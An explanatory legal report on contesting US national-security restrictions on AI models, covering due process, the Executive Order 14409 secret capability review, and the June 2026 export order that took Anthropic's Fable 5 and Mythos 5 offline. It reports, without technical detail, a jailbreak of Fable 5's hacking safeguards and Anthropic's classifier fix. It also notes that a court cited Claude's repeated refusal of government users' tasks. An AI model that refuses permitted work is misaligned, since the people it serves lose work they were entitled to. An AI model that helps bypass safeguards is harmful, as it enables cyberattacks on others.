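# How AI developers can contest and lift national-security restrictions on their models

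## How governments restrict AI models, and what due process requires

A security restriction is any government act that limits the development, release or use of an AI model on national-security grounds. Governments impose these restrictions because a capable model can help attackers break into computer networks, because officials want to keep the model from a foreign rival, or because they distrust the company that supplies it. Some restrictions apply to the model itself, such as an order to switch it off or a requirement to get a licence before foreigners may use it. Others apply to the company, usually by barring it from government contracts.

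The United States took several such steps in 2026. In February and March, President Trump and the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, shut Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, out of federal work and labelled it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products someone could sabotage or subvert. In June, the president ordered officials to build a secret test of models' cyber capabilities, and the Commerce Department issued an export order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer can dispute such a decision or change the model to remove the reason for it. The law on both options mostly predates the technology and grew out of cases about disability benefits, drivers' licences, terrorist lists and Chinese manufacturers.

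### Three meanings of "classification"

Lawyers and officials use the word "classification" for three different acts. The most familiar is making information secret, at levels such as "Confidential" or "Top Secret". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to constrain dangerous AI, describes the strictest form. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons are "born secret", meaning that a private researcher's findings count as secret from the moment they exist, even if no official has marked them.

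Classification can also mean assigning an item to an export-control category. The government keeps lists of goods, software and technology, and an item's place on a list determines whether an exporter needs a licence. In the 1990s the US Munitions List covered encryption software, so the licensing rules for arms applied when the author of an encryption program called Snuffle wanted to publish it.

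Finally, officials may designate a model or company as a security concern. A designation is an official finding that puts the model or company in a legal category with consequences attached. One example is the "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and gives developers no rights enforceable in court.

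This section mainly covers export categories and designations. Secrecy matters chiefly because it makes them harder to contest. A designation can rest on a test whose results officials share with the developer only to the extent they think appropriate.

### Appeal and remediation

An appeal here means trying to show that a restriction was wrong when the government imposed it. Remediation means changing the model or its safeguards to remove the reason for the restriction, so that the government lifts it.

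A developer may want to appeal a restriction and also change the model to address the agency's concern. Suppose an agency tests a coding model, finds that it can break into hospital networks without human help, and orders the developer to take it offline the same day. The developer believes the testers used a research version without the safeguards that every customer gets. Its engineers can also build, in about ten days, a filter that blocks the requests in question. If the developer only appeals, its customers may leave before anyone rules. If it only installs the filter, the model may be back within weeks, but the finding stays on the record, where it can count against the next model and put off hospitals that were about to sign. The developer therefore has reason to do both at once, and it needs some assurance that the agency will not treat the filter as an admission that the test was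 right.

Appeals can be very slow. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, sued in May 2024 over its place on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" and won in the federal appeals court in Washington in August 2026 (Circuit Judge Garcia, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026). Remediation is usually quicker, but it works only where the government objects to something the developer can change. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the only ground specific to Anthropic that the government still defended was a lack of trust in the company, which adding a filter to a model would not fix.

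### Due process, step by step

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving a person, including a company, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This guarantee governs how officials reach a decision. It does not forbid them to restrict a dangerous model, so a developer that gets a fair hearing may still lose.

A court first asks whether the government has taken away a property or liberty interest that the Constitution protects. If not, the inquiry ends. Property includes more than physical things, but hoping for a benefit is not enough. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that it owed him no hearing, because a property interest requires a legitimate claim of entitlement and his had ended with the contract. Mark and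 Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in an AI model that does not exist yet, although money already spent preparing one could support an argument. They advise legislators creating a licensing scheme to specify the stage of development at which the entitlement begins. A protected interest is much easier to show in a model already on sale to paying customers.

The liberty that due process protects includes a company's reputation only if the company meets the "stigma-plus" test. It must show that the government damaged its good name and also took away a legal right, or that the damage was bad enough to shut it out of its trade. The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman to whom nobody was allowed to sell alcohol. Garcia reasoned in the same way about Hesai, which did not have to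 name a contract it had lost. The public label hurt the company's reputation, and federal law made listed companies ineligible for certain contracts and loans.

A stigma-plus claim works well against a public designation but poorly against an is-informed letter, a private letter in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated item or activity. While the letter stays private, it causes little stigma, so the developer would have to base its due process claim on a property interest instead.

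Once a court has found a protected interest, it decides how much procedure the government owes. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and it has three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake, together with the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

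In *Mathews*, the Court held that officials could stop Social Security disability payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing. A recipient who won the later hearing got full retroactive relief, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. This considerably reduced the harm of a mistake. A developer whose model is taken offline by mistake has no comparable remedy unless a law provides compensation, and even compensation would not bring back customers who had moved to a competitor.

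The timing of the procedure often matters more than its form. By default, the government must give notice and a chance to respond before a restriction takes effect. For security designations, Garcia sets out minimum requirements drawn from older cases on terrorist lists. The government must tell the company that a designation is coming, share the unclassified material it plans to use, and let the company respond, at least in writing. It may postpone these steps if it shows a specific reason why early warning would do harm. Courts have let officials act first when they seized diseased food, a yacht that its owner could have sailed away, or funds that a suspected terrorist group could have moved abroad. The Pentagon argued that companies like Hesai would use a warning to hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia was not persuaded because the Pentagon never explained how a publicly traded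 company that already knew it was under scrutiny would do this.

Mark and Scher point to two driving-licence cases that are useful for AI. Georgia used to suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security, without first considering who was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to consider probable fault before suspending a licence. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), however, the Court allowed immediate suspension when a driver refused an alcohol test. By the same logic, a developer that refuses a government test has a weaker claim to a prior hearing than one that takes the test and disputes the result.

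Courts have not settled how much urgency the government must show to act without prior notice. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before its designation. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a parallel exclusion under a different statute and held, with one judge dissenting, that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. Mark and Scher's earlier view that the due-process concerns about AI licensing are negligible now looks too confident, although the licensing schemes they had in mind include hearings and are easier to defend than sudden orders.

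In the hypothetical order against the coding model, the developer has a property interest in a product on sale. If the model earns $3 million a day, a mistaken two-month shutdown costs about $180 million. The risk of error is considerable, because the order rests on a single test and the two sides disagree about which version the testers ran. More procedure would impose little burden, since a written exchange over 48 hours could settle that point. Anthropic's case depended partly on a similar factual mistake. Officials feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no such access to deployed models and could readily have cleared this up if anyone had asked.

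The government also has a strong interest in acting quickly. If anyone with an account can use the model to attack a hospital, every day of procedure carries a risk. Warning the developer could add to that risk, because a defiant developer might publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which could not then be recalled. This is the closest AI parallel to the yacht case, where the government could seize the boat without notice partly because a warned owner might have moved it out of reach. A court would probably accept an immediate shutdown on these facts, provided that the developer got the test findings and a hearing within days.

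The same order would be much harder to defend if it covered an unreleased model that the developer had agreed to hold back, because the government would then lose little by waiting. The California court reasoned similarly that worries about future versions of Claude could not excuse skipping notice, because the Pentagon controls when it installs them.

### The parts of a contest procedure

*Mathews* gives a balance and no fixed list of steps. A law that let developers contest security restrictions would have to settle at least the following:

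- Notice of the restriction, before it takes effect or very soon after.
- Reasons specific enough to answer. A developer can do nothing with "the model poses a security risk". It can respond to "the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 9 of 20 runs".
- Access to the evidence. Where part of it is secret, the developer may get an unclassified summary, or it may act through cleared counsel, a lawyer with a security clearance who may see the material on its behalf.
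- An independent decider, meaning someone other than the official who imposed the restriction.
- Time limits that bind both sides. Under the procurement law in the D.C. Circuit case, a company has 60 days to go to court after it receives notice. An agency that invokes urgency must give notice only "as soon as practicable" once it has dealt with the urgent matter.
- A stay, which suspends the order while a challenge is pending. The appeals court refused Anthropic one in April 2026. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, the judges set a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict.
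- Review by a court, with a stated standard and access to the full record.
- Conditions for lifting: what the developer has to change, who checks the change, how soon the agency must reply, and who signs the rescission, the formal withdrawal of the order.
- Compensation for a mistaken restriction. Mark and Scher note that the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment when the government takes private property, might cover money sunk into a model, but they leave the question open.

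### How courts review a security restriction

Due process is one of several grounds for challenging a restriction. Most suits against a US agency also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. Judges ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem, kept to the factors Congress allowed, and gave a genuine explanation that fits the evidence it had. They do not ask whether they would have made the same decision. This test can defeat a security designation. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg provisionally barred the Pentagon from enforcing its "Chinese military company" label against the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

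An ultra vires claim (Latin for "beyond the powers") alleges that an official acted without legal authority. Developers need it mainly when they cannot get ordinary judicial review, either because Congress has barred it or because the order came from the president, whose own acts the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover. The claim is hard to win. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Anthropic on nearly everything else but rejected this claim because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has.

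Judges also give extra weight to officials' assessments on national security, a practice known as deference, because they see less intelligence than the executive branch and are not experts in predicting threats. The Supreme Court limited this deference in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), holding that security concerns do not warrant abdication of the judicial role. Courts still reach different results within that limit. The California court saw no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The D.C. Circuit found ample support for excluding the company, partly because Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users gave it. The results differ partly because the statute in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. case covers manipulation by "any person".

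Winning in court does not always lift a restriction. A court may cancel an unlawful decision, or it may send the matter back to the agency and leave the decision in force. Garcia and the other judges sent Hesai's case back this way, as their court had done in earlier terrorist-list cases, so the company stayed on the list. The California court thought that remedy inadequate in Anthropic's case because it had found substantive as well as procedural errors. A developer that proves only that it was denied a hearing may therefore win and still have to keep its model offline until the agency decides again.

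## The secret "covered frontier model" test in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, combines the secret test for covered frontier models with a voluntary review before release. Officials have since written detailed rules for the review and have shown them to some companies but not to the public.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

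Section 3(a) gave three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests AI models for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for designating a model as a "covered frontier model". The departments were Treasury, War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). Before deciding on a model, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Under the Federal Register text, officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

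The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function because the NSA makes the decision, rather than a civilian agency that would set its standard through public rulemaking.

Section 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insider threats. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. The order does not define "trusted partner". Designation may bring a developer customers, since section 2(c) directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered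 models where appropriate.

The 30-day period in section 3(b) comes before release to "other trusted partners", although press reports describe it as a review before public release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal critique in Just Security, points out that the order sets no length for the partners' early access and no terms for anyone else's. Suppose officials take six weeks to answer a developer's request and then use all 30 days. The first trusted partner gets the model 72 days after the request, and the public gets it later, on a date the order doesn't specify.

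### Disputing a designation

A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has little information to support a challenge, because the threshold is classified and the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". If a model broke into 9 of 20 simulated networks, its developer could not tell whether the threshold was 5 or 15, so it could not tell whether one badly run test had changed the outcome.

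Officials do not have to give reasons. The phrase "as appropriate" lets them provide a full report, a single sentence or nothing. They also have no deadline for answering a request for a determination, because the 30-day limit applies only to their access to the model.

The order also provides no process for reconsidering a designation. It names only the NSA director to make the decision and gives the developer no right to submit its own test results. Officials must maintain the benchmark, so they can move the threshold, but they don't have to re-examine a model they designated a year earlier, even if most of its competitors have caught up.

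A developer also cannot know whether adding a filter that blocks hacking requests would change the test's result. Section 3(a) concerns what a model is capable of, and the filter would leave the underlying capability in place. The order does not specify whether testers run a model with its safeguards on or off.

Wilson Sonsini concludes that participating developers have limited ability to challenge a designation. The unpublished rules may fill some of these gaps, but only companies that have read them can check whether they do.

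### The two disclaimers

Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer may therefore decline the review, and an official could not rely on section 3 to demand a permit. The official might still have that power under another law, because section 5(a) preserves every agency's existing legal authority. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Wilson Sonsini notes that section 3(c) does not address export controls and calls a covered model a strong candidate for them.

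Section 5(c) denies developers enforceable rights, using a clause that presidents routinely add to executive orders. If officials kept a model for 50 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to sue on some other basis, such as a contract, a trade-secret law or the Constitution, none of which a president can remove by executive order.

### GPT-5.6, a restriction with no order to appeal

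OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first prominent model whose release was limited at the government's request. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. It said it was starting "at their request" with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites all three statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which criticizes the arrangement.

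The preview-only period lasted at least 12 days. It began more than a month before the benchmark and the review rules were due, so officials were choosing who could use a model before they had finished writing the procedure for doing so.

OpenAI had no formal decision to contest. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that wants the rules published, describes the company as agreeing to the limits "without any public order". OpenAI therefore had no published finding to rebut or stated condition to meet. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model during those days or officials finished reviewing it.

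The informal route let the company keep serving some customers, avoid a public label, and get an answer far sooner than it would have from a court. But those advantages depended on officials' goodwill, so a developer on worse terms with the administration could not count on the same treatment.

### Whether a court would hear the case

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows review only of "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A determination by the NSA director probably meets the first condition, because the order provides for no further decision. The second is much harder to meet, because a designation under the order brings no licence requirement, mandatory waiting period or penalty. A developer may lawfully release its model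 the day after receiving one.

The most helpful precedent for a developer is *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016). The Corps had told a peat-mining company that its land contained federally protected waters, but had not ordered the company to do anything. The opposite finding would have shielded the company from government enforcement suits for five years, and the Supreme Court held that losing this shield was a sufficient legal consequence. A developer would need to show a similar loss, such as losing a promise that officials will not seek export controls on models below the threshold. The order contains no such promise. The unpublished rules might, but a developer that has not seen them cannot plead it.

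The government could cite a recent ruling in its defense. In August 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by states against presidential directives on mail-in ballots. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the majority held that the states had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled them to sue, because the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch". Government lawyers could say the same of section 3. A developer that had lost sales would have a more concrete injury than the states, but it would still have to show that the designation, rather than its own decision to cooperate, caused the loss.

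Once another agency acts on the designation, the developer could dispute it when challenging that action. For example, if the Commerce Department required an export licence because the NSA had designated a model, the developer could dispute the designation as part of its case against the licence requirement. Until an agency acts, the best evidence of harm is usually government pressure, which courts address in a separate line of cases.

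In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship, although the distributors were legally free to ignore the lists. It applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), where a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group. Both cases rest on freedom of speech, so a developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, which is unsettled.

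It would then have to prove a threat. The Center for American Progress infers one from the timing, since the government approached OpenAI within weeks of the export order against Anthropic. A legal analysis on Mondaq expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. These inferences are reasonable, but there is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Just Security's critique notes that Altman publicly endorsed the order and that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company wanted mandatory evaluations. It also argues that the leading firms benefit because the scheme helps them keep out smaller competitors. A judge who accepted that account would conclude that OpenAI cooperated willingly, for business reasons.

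Customers and competitors would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that states and social-media users lacked standing because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to restrict their speech. The developer is best placed to prove what officials told it, but it may be reluctant to sue because it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model.

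Even identifying a defendant can be difficult, because a request from the president or close White House advisers may fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act. Timing is another obstacle, since judges normally dismiss disputes that have ended, and GPT-5.6 was cleared before a court could have ruled. A company that releases several models a year could plausibly invoke the exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties.

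### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the framework, its rules for the voluntary review, by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through the text with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the order does not require the administration to publish the framework.

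Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. This definition is potentially wider than the order's test, because a model could pose a national-security risk in biology while being poor at hacking. It is also narrower, because it excludes open models, which users can download and run themselves.

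During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so a developer with an objection may not know whom it has to convince. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testers are then less likely to judge a research version by mistake, but any delay falls just before a planned launch, when it harms the developer most.

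On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) gave the court a sworn account of the responses. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by September 1. The White House science office had refused to accept the request as an email attachment and asked for the text in the body of the message.

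Protect Democracy sued on September 1, arguing that the president had ordered secrecy only for the benchmark and had not contemplated classifying the framework. Two weeks later the science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced part of the release. The released pages showed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

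On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of its letter and of the index that came with it, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24 includes discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on its powers. The government cites this draft as its record of the framework's legal authority.
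- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The messages suggest that, in the joint choice of partners, a developer proposes customers and officials approve them. The government describes the names as derived from confidential customer lists that it received for national-security purposes. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview, but the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not show which company received that message.

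The government's position on classification is hard to follow. In August, a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified, suggesting that the framework was unclassified. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national-security secrets, which protects only properly classified information. Either someone classified the document after the official spoke, or at least part of it was already classified.

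The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which it said came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. In early December 2026, the framework was still unpublished and no court was known to have ruled on the exemptions. A judge can inspect the records privately and order the release of any part that no exemption covers.

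### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has given several reasons for withholding the records. According to the October letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The administration also says that the partner lists contain confidential business information, and that the draft order contains legal advice and internal deliberation that the law protects so that officials can speak frankly.

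The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. Publishing the partners' names would show foreign intelligence services which companies hold an unreleased model and are worth hacking. The voluntary design also has a security purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that early access gives agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses, but warns that developers who decline would leave gaps.

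Critics object mainly to the discretion that secrecy protects. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who clears one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's, or who holds back a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center concedes in the same article that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, has firmer evidence for a complaint about competition, because the large companies have read the rules and many smaller ones have not. El-Mallawany, who is also Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invites both corruption and mistakes that greater openness could prevent.

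The government claims it cannot separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That is plausible for technical details and customer names, but much less so for ordinary procedure, such as how many days the NSA has to answer a developer or who hears an objection, because an attacker could not use that information. A developer needs it to decide whether to submit its model, and one that was not invited to the August meetings may have to decide without it.

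## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after the company built a new filter and made several promises about working with the government. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and no court ruled on the order.

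### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Both run on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations doing defensive security work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

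According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an official request for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning.

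Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning came before the order. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. According to Cai and Haslett, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that day and argued that the bypass was too specific to unlock the model's full abilities. He did not convince the officials, one of whom said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and the White House felt it had "proof".

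Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Measured against the steps that Judge Garcia later set out in Hesai's case, the company had a few hours' warning and could respond by telephone, but by its own account the government had not given it the unclassified material when the order took effect.

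### From a ban on foreigners to a global shutdown

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's quotations from the letter. Anthropic needed an individual licence "until further notice" before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence.

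The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and also include companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a bank in London, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

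Lutnick apparently intended the order to take the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realizing the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. That reply could have hurt the government if a court had reviewed the order, because export law regulates what goes abroad or reaches foreigners and gives Commerce no general power to take a product away from Americans.

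Commerce normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department fairly regularly sends them to American chip and equipment makers to require licences for sales to particular Chinese customers. The article found no precedent for a letter covering every foreign national worldwide.

### The case for acting the same day

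Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos-class models had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards made a public release acceptable, but outside researchers got past them within days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, describing the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls when it refused. A White House official similarly told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals).

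In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents the legal version of this argument, which is that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. A company can switch a hosted model back on after a mistaken shutdown, but nobody can reverse a successful attack on a hospital.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unusual. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security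 executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. On June 14, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic's tests covered what this jailbreak produced, but officials also worried about what a better one might produce. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. That concession supports the officials' caution, but it also means that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance.

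The need for speed does not explain why officials gave Anthropic so little information, because a one-page description of the finding would have taken them little time. They had already spent hours asking the company to act, so they were not trying to surprise it, and Amazon had told it about the flaw.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Three days later, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. The members asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement, how long that would take and who would decide. They also asked whether, before issuing the order, officials had told Anthropic the factual basis for their concern and given it a chance to fix the problem.

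On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organizations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. He called the two models "Covered Models", but this was not a designation under Executive Order 14409, whose test did not yet exist.

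The exemption went first to Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense if the main danger was who used the model, since Anthropic could name every organization that received Mythos 5 but not the members of the public using Fable 5.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required" and reports that he relied on an updated evaluation of diversion risk and on Anthropic's commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was again available to some US organizations, and Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners.

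### A fix without a published standard

Anthropic removed the restriction through remediation, although officials had given at least four different reasons for concern:

- Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could fix this by changing the safeguards.
- A China-linked group was suspected of having used Mythos, which Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported as part of the reason for the order. Anthropic could check its customers more closely, but a better filter on Fable 5 would not address the problem.
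- Military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. This was the risk that Lutnick named in the June 12 letter. Whether Anthropic could reduce it enough depended on how officials measured it.
- The government's own defenses were not ready. An official told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. No change to the model could have met that condition.

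To address the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

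The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested Anthropic's changes. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem, that both bodies found its changes inadequate, and that it then made more. The heads of various agencies gradually approved the result. Anthropic does not mention a rejected version. It writes that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is harder to understand why Fable 5 was kept offline, but CAISI's findings are not public.

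No public document states what the fix had to achieve. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns, but this promise included no measure of success. The 99% figure is Anthropic's result, and nobody has said whether 95% would have been enough or why the earlier attempt failed.

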